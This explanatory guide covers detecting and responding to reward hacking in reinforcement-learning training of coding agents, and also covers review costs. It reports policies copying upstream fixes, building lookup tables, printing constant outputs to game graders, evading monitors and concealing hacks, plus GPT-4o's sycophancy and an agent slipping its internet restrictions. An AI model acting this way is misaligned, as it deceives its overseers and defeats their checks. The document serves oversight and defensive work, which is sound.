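A maintainer can't tell from a reward of 1 how the policy earned it. Zarov and colleagues extracted a record of every session, with all tool results, all errors and the reason the session ended. The Accio Team also linked each attempt to its model checkpoint, its grader and the version of its environment (the files, tools and services the agent works with).

The software team needs both kinds of information. The actions show whether the policy repaired the export function or found the official fix somewhere. The versions help rule out innocent explanations. If the pass rate jumps at update 90 and someone replaced a test file at update 89, the policy may not have changed.

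The log should also record crashes. Zarov and colleagues warn that when an environment returns a zero because something broke, training treats it as a real failure. These zeros tend to occur with particular behaviour, so they bias what the policy learns. For example, if running the full test suite often exhausts the memory, the policy may learn to stop running it.

The Accio Team tracked the number of turns, the length of each attempt and the pattern of tool calls alongside the reward. In one run, the reward stayed flat for a long time while the use of parallel tool calls varied a lot. The reward began to rise only after that behaviour settled. The team treats such a change as a reason to look at the rollouts, not to intervene automatically.

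### Which rollouts to read

As in reviews of the grader's decisions, maintainers should choose some of the rollouts they read at random. They should choose the rest from where hacks are more likely.

Human reviewers can check sudden rises in reward and large groups of sessions with exactly the same score. One of Zarov and colleagues' environments asked agents to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that value.

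The highest-scoring attempts also deserve attention. In another environment, agents had to write a C compiler. One agent ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the results in a lookup table. The environment renamed variables and changed the spacing in programs to catch such tables, but the table still matched all 518 altered programs. This attempt scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt.

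Zarov and colleagues ran an audit round every one to three days, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. They checked for repeated scores and searched for suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files or downloading from code-hosting sites. For the three best sessions in each of 147 environments (at most 441 sessions per round), they also rebuilt the submitted work from its editing history and checked what it did.

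### How many rollouts people would have to read

Suppose a behaviour appears in a share q of rollouts. A random sample of n rollouts misses it completely with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the team needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q), which is about 3/q when q is small

The Accio Team confirmed four hacks in 4,352 trajectories, or about 0.092%. The table gives the reading needed at that rate and at three others, if each rollout takes half an hour:

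| Share of rollouts with the behaviour | Rollouts to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 15 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 150 hours |
| 0.092% (Occamy-1.0) | about 3,260 | 1,630 hours |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 15,000 hours |

At Occamy's rate, one maintainer would need most of a working year to be reasonably sure of seeing a single example. The half-hour estimate may also be too low, since rollouts in Xiaomi's run averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and would take five hours or more to read in full.

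These figures are minimums. If maintainers recognise only 80% of the hacks they read, they need to read about 375 rollouts instead of 299. A single example can also look like an accident. To have a 95% chance of seeing three, maintainers need to read about 6.3/q rollouts, where q is the fraction of rollouts that show the behaviour. For a behaviour at 1%, that is about 630.

The rate also changes during a run. If the team spreads 300 readings evenly over 200 updates and a shortcut appears only in the last 20, maintainers will read only 30 rollouts from those updates, so they should judge each period separately. Thirty readings per 20 updates give them a 95% chance of seeing a shortcut once it reaches 10% of rollouts, which may still be early enough to act.

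Human-only audits can find common hacks, but finding rare ones requires a program or model to narrow the search. Suppose a hack occurs in 0.1% of rollouts, and a detector flags 1% of all rollouts, including 80% of the hacks. About 8% of the flagged rollouts are then hacks, so maintainers need to read only 36 flagged rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing one, compared with about 3,000 random rollouts. They still need to read random rollouts as well, in case the detector misses some kinds of hack entirely.

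### Confirming a hack

A detector's flag doesn't prove that a response is reward hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), an LLM judge rates each response from 0 to 10 for how strongly it shows reward hacking, where 10 means the response makes no real attempt at the task and is designed only to make the evaluation report success. The score helps reviewers decide what to read first, but a strange-looking patch can be legitimate, and a tidy one may have been copied.

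The Accio Team set a stricter standard for Occamy-1.0. Rule-based programs screened the trajectories, and every trajectory was then reviewed in the context of its task. Any case not judged clean received an independent second review. The team compared the high-risk judgments with the raw sequence of tool calls, and confirmed a hack only when it could causally link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. Ordinary mistakes did not count as hacks. Cases with missing evidence stayed "unknown" and went to human review.

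All four confirmed hacks came from repeated attempts at the same task. The Accio Team infers that hacking at this model's scale came mainly from faulty tasks and evaluations, not from strategic deception by the model. The hacks' concentration in one task supports this inference, but four cases are few, and the strict standard for confirming a hack excludes cases where the evidence was inconclusive.

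*MiMo-V2.6* describes a hack that would meet the standard. A policy that had to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest installed a newer release that already contained the fix and read its source code. The patch might be good, and a maintainer who saw only the patch might accept it. The hack is visible only in the policy's actions, and rewarding it teaches the policy to look for answers instead of repairing code.

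The maintainers can often test directly whether a policy relies on a suspected route to pass a task. They block the route, rerun the same policy several times and see whether it still passes. If successes fall from seven in eight to zero, the policy probably depended on that route.

### Who does the reading

The three reports assign much of the work to models and programs, and they are less specific about people:

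| Model | Done by models or programs | Done by people | Not attributed to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6 | A model grader confirmed hacks and set their reward to zero; another agent searched for exploits before training | No reading stage assigned specifically to people | Regular offline audits of trajectories |
| Avalon-M1 | Automated extraction of session records | No separate human stage described | Rebuilding the best sessions, confirming findings on the raw logs and making repairs |
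| Occamy-1.0 | Rule-based detectors | Review of cases that the evidence left unresolved | The two rounds of review and the check against raw tool calls |

None of them gives the number of training transcripts that people read. Anthropic's disclosures, as summarised by third parties, also describe a mostly automated process. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a pipeline periodically sampled transcripts from training and measured internal signals associated with concepts such as deception. It flagged transcripts with unusually strong signals, grouped them and filtered for concerning behaviour. *Reward Hacking*, from the same set of summaries, reports that people checked every attempt with a maximum score, but these attempts came from evaluations of the model, not from training.

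Automated reading is unavoidable at this scale, since Xiaomi's policy produced about 25,000 rollouts per update.

### What to do about a confirmed hack

#### Remove the reward

The quickest response is to set the hack's reward to zero, as *MiMo-V2.6* describes. Its model grader compared all the attempts at a task in a shared workspace, where it could inspect the code and run tests. When it confirmed that a patch depended on a leaked or outside answer, the system treated the patch as a failure and recalculated the group's advantages. As with a maintainer's rejection, this lowers the copied patch's advantage and raises the advantage of any patches that passed without copying. Xiaomi then adjusted the advantages for the quality of each passing patch.

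The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training, but 2% of the roughly 25,000 rollouts in each update would still be 500. The figure also counts only the hacks that auditors detected. A hack that the grader misses keeps its full reward, so training can favour concealment, and a falling count may mean either fewer hacks or better-hidden ones. A separate audit that does not affect the reward can help distinguish the two.

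The team could instead drop flagged rollouts from training. *Steering RL Training* compared this with penalising them and found that penalties reduced reward hacking more. When the monitor was less accurate, however, penalties did more damage to coding performance, probably because penalising a false alarm pushes the policy away from good work, while dropping it only wastes a rollout. Some policies in the experiments also learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. The maintainers should therefore check a sample of flagged rollouts before the team starts applying penalties.

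#### Repair the environment

Zeroing rewards leaves the weakness in the environment, so later rollouts can still exploit it. During their run, Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Many addressed crashes, broken tasks and faulty grading, but 60 environments had exposed some form of the reference answer to the model, often through feedback or error messages. The team had audited the environments before launch but discovered many kinds of problem only in the policy's own rollouts.

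After a repair, the policy often found another way to hack the reward. After the team removed later commits from the version history of one set of software tasks, 24 of 66 sessions in an audit downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, while the others averaged 0.05. Zarov and colleagues concluded that a repair should guarantee the property that matters, which here was that the policy could not get the fix by any route. Some safeguards also blocked legitimate solutions, so a maintainer should test a few of these after each repair.

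*SearchArt* (2026) applies a similar precaution to its automated auditor. After each experiment, its developers added newly discovered hacks to the auditor's instructions. They tested the auditor on old failures, deliberately constructed hacks and normal trajectories. The normal trajectories matter because an auditor that flags everything would pass the other two tests.

#### Return to an earlier checkpoint

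If the policy already uses the shortcut regularly, the team may need to restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy. The last checkpoint before anyone noticed the shortcut is usually too late. Wang and colleagues, whose planted biases produced the repeated sign-offs described earlier, recommend first identifying the shortcut and then measuring how common it is at widely spaced checkpoints. The auditor then looks more closely at the interval in which it becomes more common.

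For example, maintainers might find that the patch handles only the printed example in 1% of rollouts at update 50, 2% at update 100 and 35% at update 150. They would then check updates 110 to 140, repair the tests and restart from a point before the sharp rise. Without the repaired tests, the policy would probably learn the trick again. Wang and colleagues mostly traced shortcuts that were visible in wording or layout, and they expect subtler ones to need stronger evaluation or human review.

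#### Stop

Some findings justify pausing training before anyone knows the full cause. In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks on unreleased models. It built a classifier to monitor these environments and modified the classifier to avoid encouraging the model to evade it. Most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were to stay paused until someone could review them manually. In a later post, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking and improving monitoring become harder as models advance.

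The software team should decide in advance which findings stop a run and who can stop it. If a hack is confined to one task, the team might only need to remove that task. If the policy reaches a system outside its sandbox, the maintainer on duty should be able to halt training immediately, without first persuading the person responsible for the schedule.

### The GPT-4o release

Human checks before release need the same authority as checks during the run. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI describes the incident in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

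The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of 20%, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.74. If the weight rises to 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.78 to 0.74.

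Before launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests and an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their responses. The behavioural evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the model. Internal experts also talked to it. Some worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it.

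OpenAI launched the new version despite the testers' subjective doubts, because of the favourable results and positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began reverting to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

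OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and unsuitable personality could block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
- Spot checks by experts would carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some models would go through an additional test phase with volunteers.
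- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

#### User approval and expert review

A thumbs-up means that someone liked a reply, while an expert tester judges whether the reply meets a standard of good behaviour. OpenAI's standard includes a written specification that discourages sycophancy. People often like being agreed with, so the two judgments differ on sycophantic replies.

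The A/B test was also not fully independent of the training, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. A model trained to earn users' approval should do well on such measures whether or not it has become more useful. The testers' unease was among the few pieces of evidence that did not depend on user approval.

The software team could make the same mistake by training a model on which patches customers click to accept and then testing it by its acceptance rate. Before release, maintainers should instead compare patches from the old and new models on fresh tasks, without knowing which model wrote each one.

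#### Authority to hold a release

In April 2025, safety evaluations could block an OpenAI launch, but expert testers could only report concerns. However many testers there were, their concerns could stop a launch only if someone else gave them more weight than the metrics.

A short hold is easier to justify than giving every tester a permanent veto. Experienced people also feel uneasy about good models, so a veto could block those too, and OpenAI does not report how often its testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well. In the GPT-4o case, a day or two would have allowed someone to turn the testers' sense that the model was "slightly off" into a specific question, give both versions prompts containing mistaken beliefs and bad plans, and count how often each version endorsed them.

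The software team can let any maintainer hold a release by describing a concern and pointing to at least one example. The team then designs a test for that concern, and a senior maintainer who is not responsible for the launch date decides whether the result is good enough to lift the hold.

#### What has changed at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off, since a model that stays in scope may also give up too easily, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

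PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the shelved model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and showed more deception. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after an agent working on a training task reached a public chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* adds that the company was conducting a much broader review of what its models had done during training and evaluation.

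The Astra decision fits the 2025 promise to let behaviour problems block a launch. But it followed months of publicised security incidents, and OpenAI had test results showing that the model had regressed. In April 2025 the main warning was that some testers felt something was off, and the Astra decision does not show whether a warning that vague would now be enough to delay a release.

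## What review costs and how to budget for it

The software team now has work for maintainers at every stage, from vetting tasks to holding a release, and must decide how much of it to pay for. Wages for the main reviews are the most visible cost but can be less than half of the total.

### The parts of the cost

The cost of reviewers' time is the number of reviews multiplied by the time per review and the hourly rate. Review also has several other costs.

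Finding suitable reviewers takes time and money. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. At a 2% acceptance rate, filling 20 places would require 1,000 applicants, and interviewing each for 15 minutes would take 250 hours. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor has an AI system conduct its first interviews and pays $250 for a successful referral.

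New reviewers have to learn the guidelines and practise, and the client does not always pay for this time. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, the pseudonymous writer circe describes a friend who went through two hours of unpaid onboarding and an hour-long webinar before he could label mathematics problems.

Repeated reviews and adjudication increase the cost. In OpenAI's Project Stagecraft, freelance specialists write simulations of their own work. The supplier, Handshake AI, reviews each submission twice, and OpenAI reviews it a third time, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026).

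Chips also cost money while the run waits for verdicts. In the earlier direct-reward example, 13 maintainers reviewed 26 patches per update, and waiting for them added 200 hours to the run. Their 5,200 half-hour reviews would cost $156,000 at $60 an hour. If the team rents 64 chips at an assumed $3 an hour each, the waiting costs another $38,400. With 1,024 chips it costs $614,400, about four times as much as the reviews. A team with that many chips should hire more maintainers to share the same reviews. Doubling their number to 26 would halve the wait and save about $307,000. Training the 13 new maintainers for eight hours each would cost about $6,200.

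### What workers receive and what laboratories pay

*This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, CNN, February 2026) reported that experts could earn up to hundreds of dollars an hour grading AI responses. Mercor recruits most heavily in software engineering, followed by finance, medicine and law. By October, recruiters were advertising up to $120 an hour for software engineers and $400 for civil rights attorneys, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cites Bloomberg.

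These are advertised maximums, and typical pay is much lower. The Swedish report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from Dagens PS, says Mercor puts its own average at $111 an hour and the industry average for AI trainers at $31. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions pay above $50 an hour on some OpenAI assignments in September 2026.

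| Work | Reported pay per hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI training in general | $31 | Average, compiled by Mercor from salary websites |
| Some OpenAI assignments | Above $50 | Press report |
| OpenAI's Project Stagecraft | At least $50 | Newsletter report |
| All Mercor experts | $111 | Average, from Mercor |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 | Advertised |
| Doctors, through Mercor | $110 to $250 | Advertised |
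| Condensed-matter physicists | Up to $170 | Advertised |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | Advertised |

An advertised rate may not apply to every task. circe's friend saw a job advertised at $50 an hour, but half of his tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25. He earned nothing for a question that the model answered too quickly.

Laboratories that hire through a supplier pay more than the worker receives. Gold reports that Mercor was paying experts more than $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, when its annualised revenue was over $500 million. Dagens PS gives later figures of over $4 million a day, or about $1.46 billion a year, against revenue of $2 billion. In both cases, experts received about 73% of revenue, so a laboratory would pay roughly $1.37 for each dollar an expert received. At that rate, a maintainer who earns $60 an hour would cost the laboratory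 about $82 an hour. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded and revenue may include other services.

Sometimes the difference is much larger. TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI said it believed it was paying $12.50 an hour for contractors employed through Sama, an annotation company. One of those contractors said that he and his colleagues in Kenya had received about $1.

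Suppliers' revenue gives some idea of laboratories' total spending. Gold cites an estimate from the research company PitchBook that the industry is worth at least $17 billion, but that figure covers many clients and kinds of work. Cox reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors for a single project, Project Lily. If 300 of them worked 20 hours a week at $50 an hour, their pay alone would be $300,000 a week.

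### How long review takes in practice

The repair of SWE-bench Pro is one of the few projects with published hours. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded 89. They report that 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours on the work.

The engineers spent 404 hours judging flags on 200 tasks, or about two hours per flagged task. Averaging those hours over all 480 tasks gives about 50 minutes each, which is misleading because the hours went only to the flagged tasks. Most of the other repairs came from a final pass over the whole set, which changed only the grading files in 223 tasks. At $60 to $120 an hour, the 404 hours would cost about $24,000 to $48,000, or about $120 to $240 per flagged task.

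The engineers spent some of this time on false alarms. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, and reviewing those flags would have taken about 90 hours if they took as long as typical ones. In 26 of the 45, the automated audit had wrongly flagged the instructions as giving away the solution. A better detector for that defect could have saved about 50 hours.

Spending two hours on one task can be worthwhile because a training run may use it hundreds of times. If a run of 256,000 rollouts drew evenly on 731 tasks, each task would supply about 350 rollouts. Reviewing those individually at 20 minutes each would take about 117 hours, so repairing a faulty task takes much less time than correcting its rewards one by one.

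Each task needed an engineer who wrote its programming language professionally, so many people shared the work, averaging less than 18 hours each. Eight hours of training per person would have added 184 hours, or 46%, to the total. A small project that needs many specialists therefore requires a lot of training time relative to the work done.

Models can be much cheaper than people for routine annotation such as image captioning. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) calls expert captions prohibitively expensive at scale. In one of the paper's datasets, three people described each image aloud and a language model rewrote the descriptions. If each description took two minutes, the 50,000 images used for training would have taken people 5,000 hours, or $155,000 at the industry's average pay. In RubiCap's own method, five models caption each image and one of them writes a rubric from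 the results. At an assumed 10 cents per image, the same set would cost $5,000.

### A worked budget

Suppose a run produces 100,000 rollouts, and a maintainer takes 20 minutes to review one and earns $60 an hour. Reviewing everything would take about 33,300 hours and cost $2 million. Reviewing 3,000 rollouts would take 1,000 hours and cost $60,000. Reviewing one fifth of those a second time would add 200 hours and $12,000.

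The other costs depend on how the team organises the work. Here the team hires 20 maintainers through a supplier, and training continues while they review.

| Item | Assumptions | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviews | 3,000 rollouts, 20 minutes each | 1,000 | $60,000 |
| Second reviews | 600 rollouts, 20 minutes each | 200 | $12,000 |
| Adjudication | 150 disagreements, 30 minutes each, at $120 an hour | 75 | $9,000 |
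| Training | 8 hours for each of 20 maintainers | 160 | $9,600 |
| Planted cases | 100 cases that take an hour each to build, and 200 reviews of them | 167 | $10,000 |
| Supplier's charge | 37% of pay | – | $37,200 |
| Total | | 1,602 | $137,800 |

The total is more than twice the cost of the first reviews. The time per review is the least certain assumption. The next table shows the pay for first and second reviews when one assumption changes at a time. In the budget above, that pay is $72,000.

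| Assumption | Low | High | Range of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per review | 10 minutes | 2 hours | $36,000 to $432,000 |
| Hourly pay | $31 | $120 | $37,200 to $144,000 |
| Share reviewed twice | None | All | $60,000 to $120,000 |

The engineers spent two hours on each flagged task in SWE-bench Pro. If maintainers read rollouts as long as Xiaomi's in full, at five hours each, the same 3,600 reviews would cost $1.08 million. The team should therefore decide what a review includes, such as the patch and the main actions that led to it, before asking for quotes.

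A small pilot makes the estimate much more reliable. Each extra minute per review adds $3,600 to this budget. If review times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, timing 50 reviews would estimate the average to within about four minutes and cost about $1,000. The pilot should include escalated cases, which may take longer.

Cutting the time per review saves money but lowers quality. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 patches are bad, and maintainers catch half of the bad ones if they spend 10 minutes on every patch, or 80% if they spend 20. The 10-minute reviews cost $30,000 and find 300 bad patches. Doubling the time costs another $30,000 and finds 180 more, at $167 each. That is less than the $250 per undetected error assumed for the escalation threshold, so the extra time is worth paying for.

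Reviewers who have to rush may also take shortcuts. A contractor told Bianet that a client had sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay from anyone who exceeded it. Such rules make reviewers more tempted to have a chatbot do the review. If they do, the client pays an expert's rate for chatbot output.

### More cases or more reviewers per case

With a fixed number of reviews, the team can cover many patches once or fewer patches several times. To estimate average quality, it should usually cover more patches. If n patches each receive k reviews, the variance of the average score is

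variance = (variance between patches + reviewer noise / k) / n

Suppose the variance between patches and the variance from review noise are both 1.0, and the team can pay for 600 reviews. Reviewing 600 patches once each gives a standard error of 0.058. Reviewing 200 patches three times each gives 0.082, because the team sees fewer patches and the variance between them is as large as the review noise.

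This changes if each new case is expensive to prepare. If preparing a case costs C and one review costs R, the best number of reviews per case is

k = √((C / R) × (reviewer noise / variance between cases))

Rollouts from the current run already exist, so C, the cost of obtaining a case, is close to zero, and one review per rollout is best. A planted case that takes an hour to build costs $60, and a review costs $20. With equal variances, k, the number of reviews per case, is √3, or about 1.7, so the team should have two people review each planted case.

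The number of maintainers also affects how precise the average acceptance rate is. If individual maintainers' rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, an average based on five maintainers has an uncertainty of about 3.6 points from differences in strictness alone, however many patches they read. With 20 maintainers, this falls to about 1.8 points. The team can keep one review per patch and divide the patches among more people.

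Several reviews of the same case are worthwhile when the individual verdict matters. For example, if maintainers are each right 80% of the time, 600 reviews at one per patch produce about 480 correct verdicts and 120 wrong ones. With two reviews per patch, and a third when they disagree, the same 600 reviews cover about 259 patches and produce about 232 correct verdicts and 27 wrong ones. These figures assume that maintainers make independent mistakes.

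The 600 single verdicts are generally better for training a reward model, since random mistakes partly average out across patches. The smaller, more accurate set is better for testing a grader or deciding whether a suspected hack is real. A second review is also worthwhile when the verdict on an unusual patch is used directly as the reward, because the update may rely heavily on that verdict.

### Correcting many scores with a few reviews

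The team may also want to know how many of the policy's patches maintainers would accept overall. It can combine the tests' scores on every patch with a small random sample of reviews, using a method called prediction-powered inference:

reviewed estimate = grader's mean on all cases + mean difference between reviewer and grader on the reviewed cases

Suppose 80% of 100,000 patches pass the tests. Maintainers review 200 of the patches, chosen at random, and their acceptance rate is 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate on those 200. Subtracting 24 from 80 gives an estimate that maintainers would accept 56% of all 100,000 patches.

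The correction varies from one sample to another. If all the differences are false accepts, the reviewer's score minus the test score is −1 on 24% of the reviewed patches and 0 on the rest. The correction's standard error is then √(0.24 × 0.76 / 200), or about 3.0 points. The uncertainty in the tests' mean is negligible because it is calculated over so many patches. An estimate from the 200 reviews alone would have a standard error of √(0.56 × 0.44 / 200), or about 3.5 points.

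To reach 3.0 points without the tests' scores, the team would need about 270 reviews, so the method saves 70 reviews, or $1,400. The saving is modest because the tests are often wrong. It grows as the grader improves:

| Grader | Standard error from 200 reviews alone | Standard error with grader's scores added | Reviews needed alone for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly passes 24% of all patches | 3.5 points | 3.0 points | 270 |
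| Wrongly passes 5% of all patches | 3.1 points | 1.5 points | 790 |
| Passes 80% of patches at random | 3.5 points | 4.5 points | 121 |

In each row, the grader passes 80% of patches. In the last one, its scores have nothing to do with quality, so adding them makes the estimate worse. The team can prevent this by giving the grader a weight w between 0 and 1:

reviewed estimate = reviewers' mean + w × (grader's mean on all cases − grader's mean on the reviewed cases)

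A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The best weight is roughly the covariance between the grader's and reviewers' verdicts, divided by the variance of the grader's verdicts. It is zero for the random grader and about 0.7 for the tests in the first row, where it reduces the standard error to 2.9 points.

This method corrects an average but doesn't identify the bad patches, so it can't correct individual rewards. It also needs randomly chosen cases, or the weighting described earlier if the sample includes escalated cases.

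An estimate like this can show whether quality is falling during a run, but small changes are expensive to detect. Suppose the tests passed 70% of patches at an earlier checkpoint and maintainers accepted 12 points fewer, for an estimate of 58%. The later estimate of 56% is 2 points lower, but with 200 reviews at each checkpoint, the standard error of the change is 3.8 points. Reducing it to one point would take 2,880 reviews, or about $57,600, per checkpoint. The team can afford to check for small declines only occasionally, though it can check often for large ones.

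### Whether human review is worth its price

One argument against human review is that model calls are much cheaper. Rajan spent $45.88 on model calls to compare 873 training patches with their reference fixes, or about 5 cents per patch, not counting the cost of running the code. A 20-minute human review costs $20, nearly 400 times as much. As model prices fall, the same money buys more automated checks, while experts' time does not get cheaper in the same way.

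Models can also do better than people at some of this work. On CapArena, a test in which GPT-4.1 chooses the better of two image captions, captions from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RubiCap's rubrics beat those from human experts. People might not agree with GPT-4.1's choices, although Huang and colleagues consider CapArena closer to human preferences than other automatic measures.

Expert knowledge may also lose its value quickly. circe argues that models trained on expert data can then produce similar data more cheaply, which removes the need for the experts. Dagens PS describes a mathematician who writes problems he believes no model will solve for two years, then sees ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. Ye and Benton's experiments also suggest that training can need far fewer expert judgments than having an expert score every output.

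Laboratories nevertheless keep buying human work. Mercor's reported payments to experts rose from over $1 million to over $4 million a day within months, and its chief executive says demand is three to four times what the company can supply. He has an interest in saying so. Demand for new kinds of expertise can also grow while models take over work that required older kinds.

The best argument for human review is that people can find errors that graders share, which a comparison of cost per verdict leaves out. Suppose a grader makes 100 confident errors on 3,000 patches, and a second model repeats 96% of them, the rate that Rao and Callison-Burch found for one decision model's most confident mistakes. At 5 cents a patch, the second model finds the other four errors for $150. If maintainers read all 3,000 patches for $60,000 and catch 80% of the remaining 96 errors, they find about 77, at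 roughly $780 each.

Paying $250 to find an isolated error is too much, but it can be a good price for finding a trick that would ruin a $20,000 run. The maintainers don't need to read every patch to find one. Reading 100 random patches costs $2,000 and gives them a 95% chance of finding a trick that appears in 3% of patches.

Automated checks can also find a grader's errors. In Rajan's study, running the tests exposed the LLM judge's mistakes without human review. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, small models trained on one judge's scores learned to praise themselves instead of describing the image. When GPT-4.1 judged the captions, one of these models won only 7.8% of comparisons with its untrained version, so a different model could detect the failure. A team should try such cheap checks before paying maintainers to look for the same problems.

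Maintainers' time is most useful on questions that code cannot settle and where models are likely to agree for the wrong reason, such as whether a patch will be easy to maintain. The team can also review random patches to check whether this spending is still justified. If maintainers read 300 confidently graded patches of one kind and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. Those reviews cost $6,000, but the team could then review fewer patches of that kind until the policy or the grader changes.
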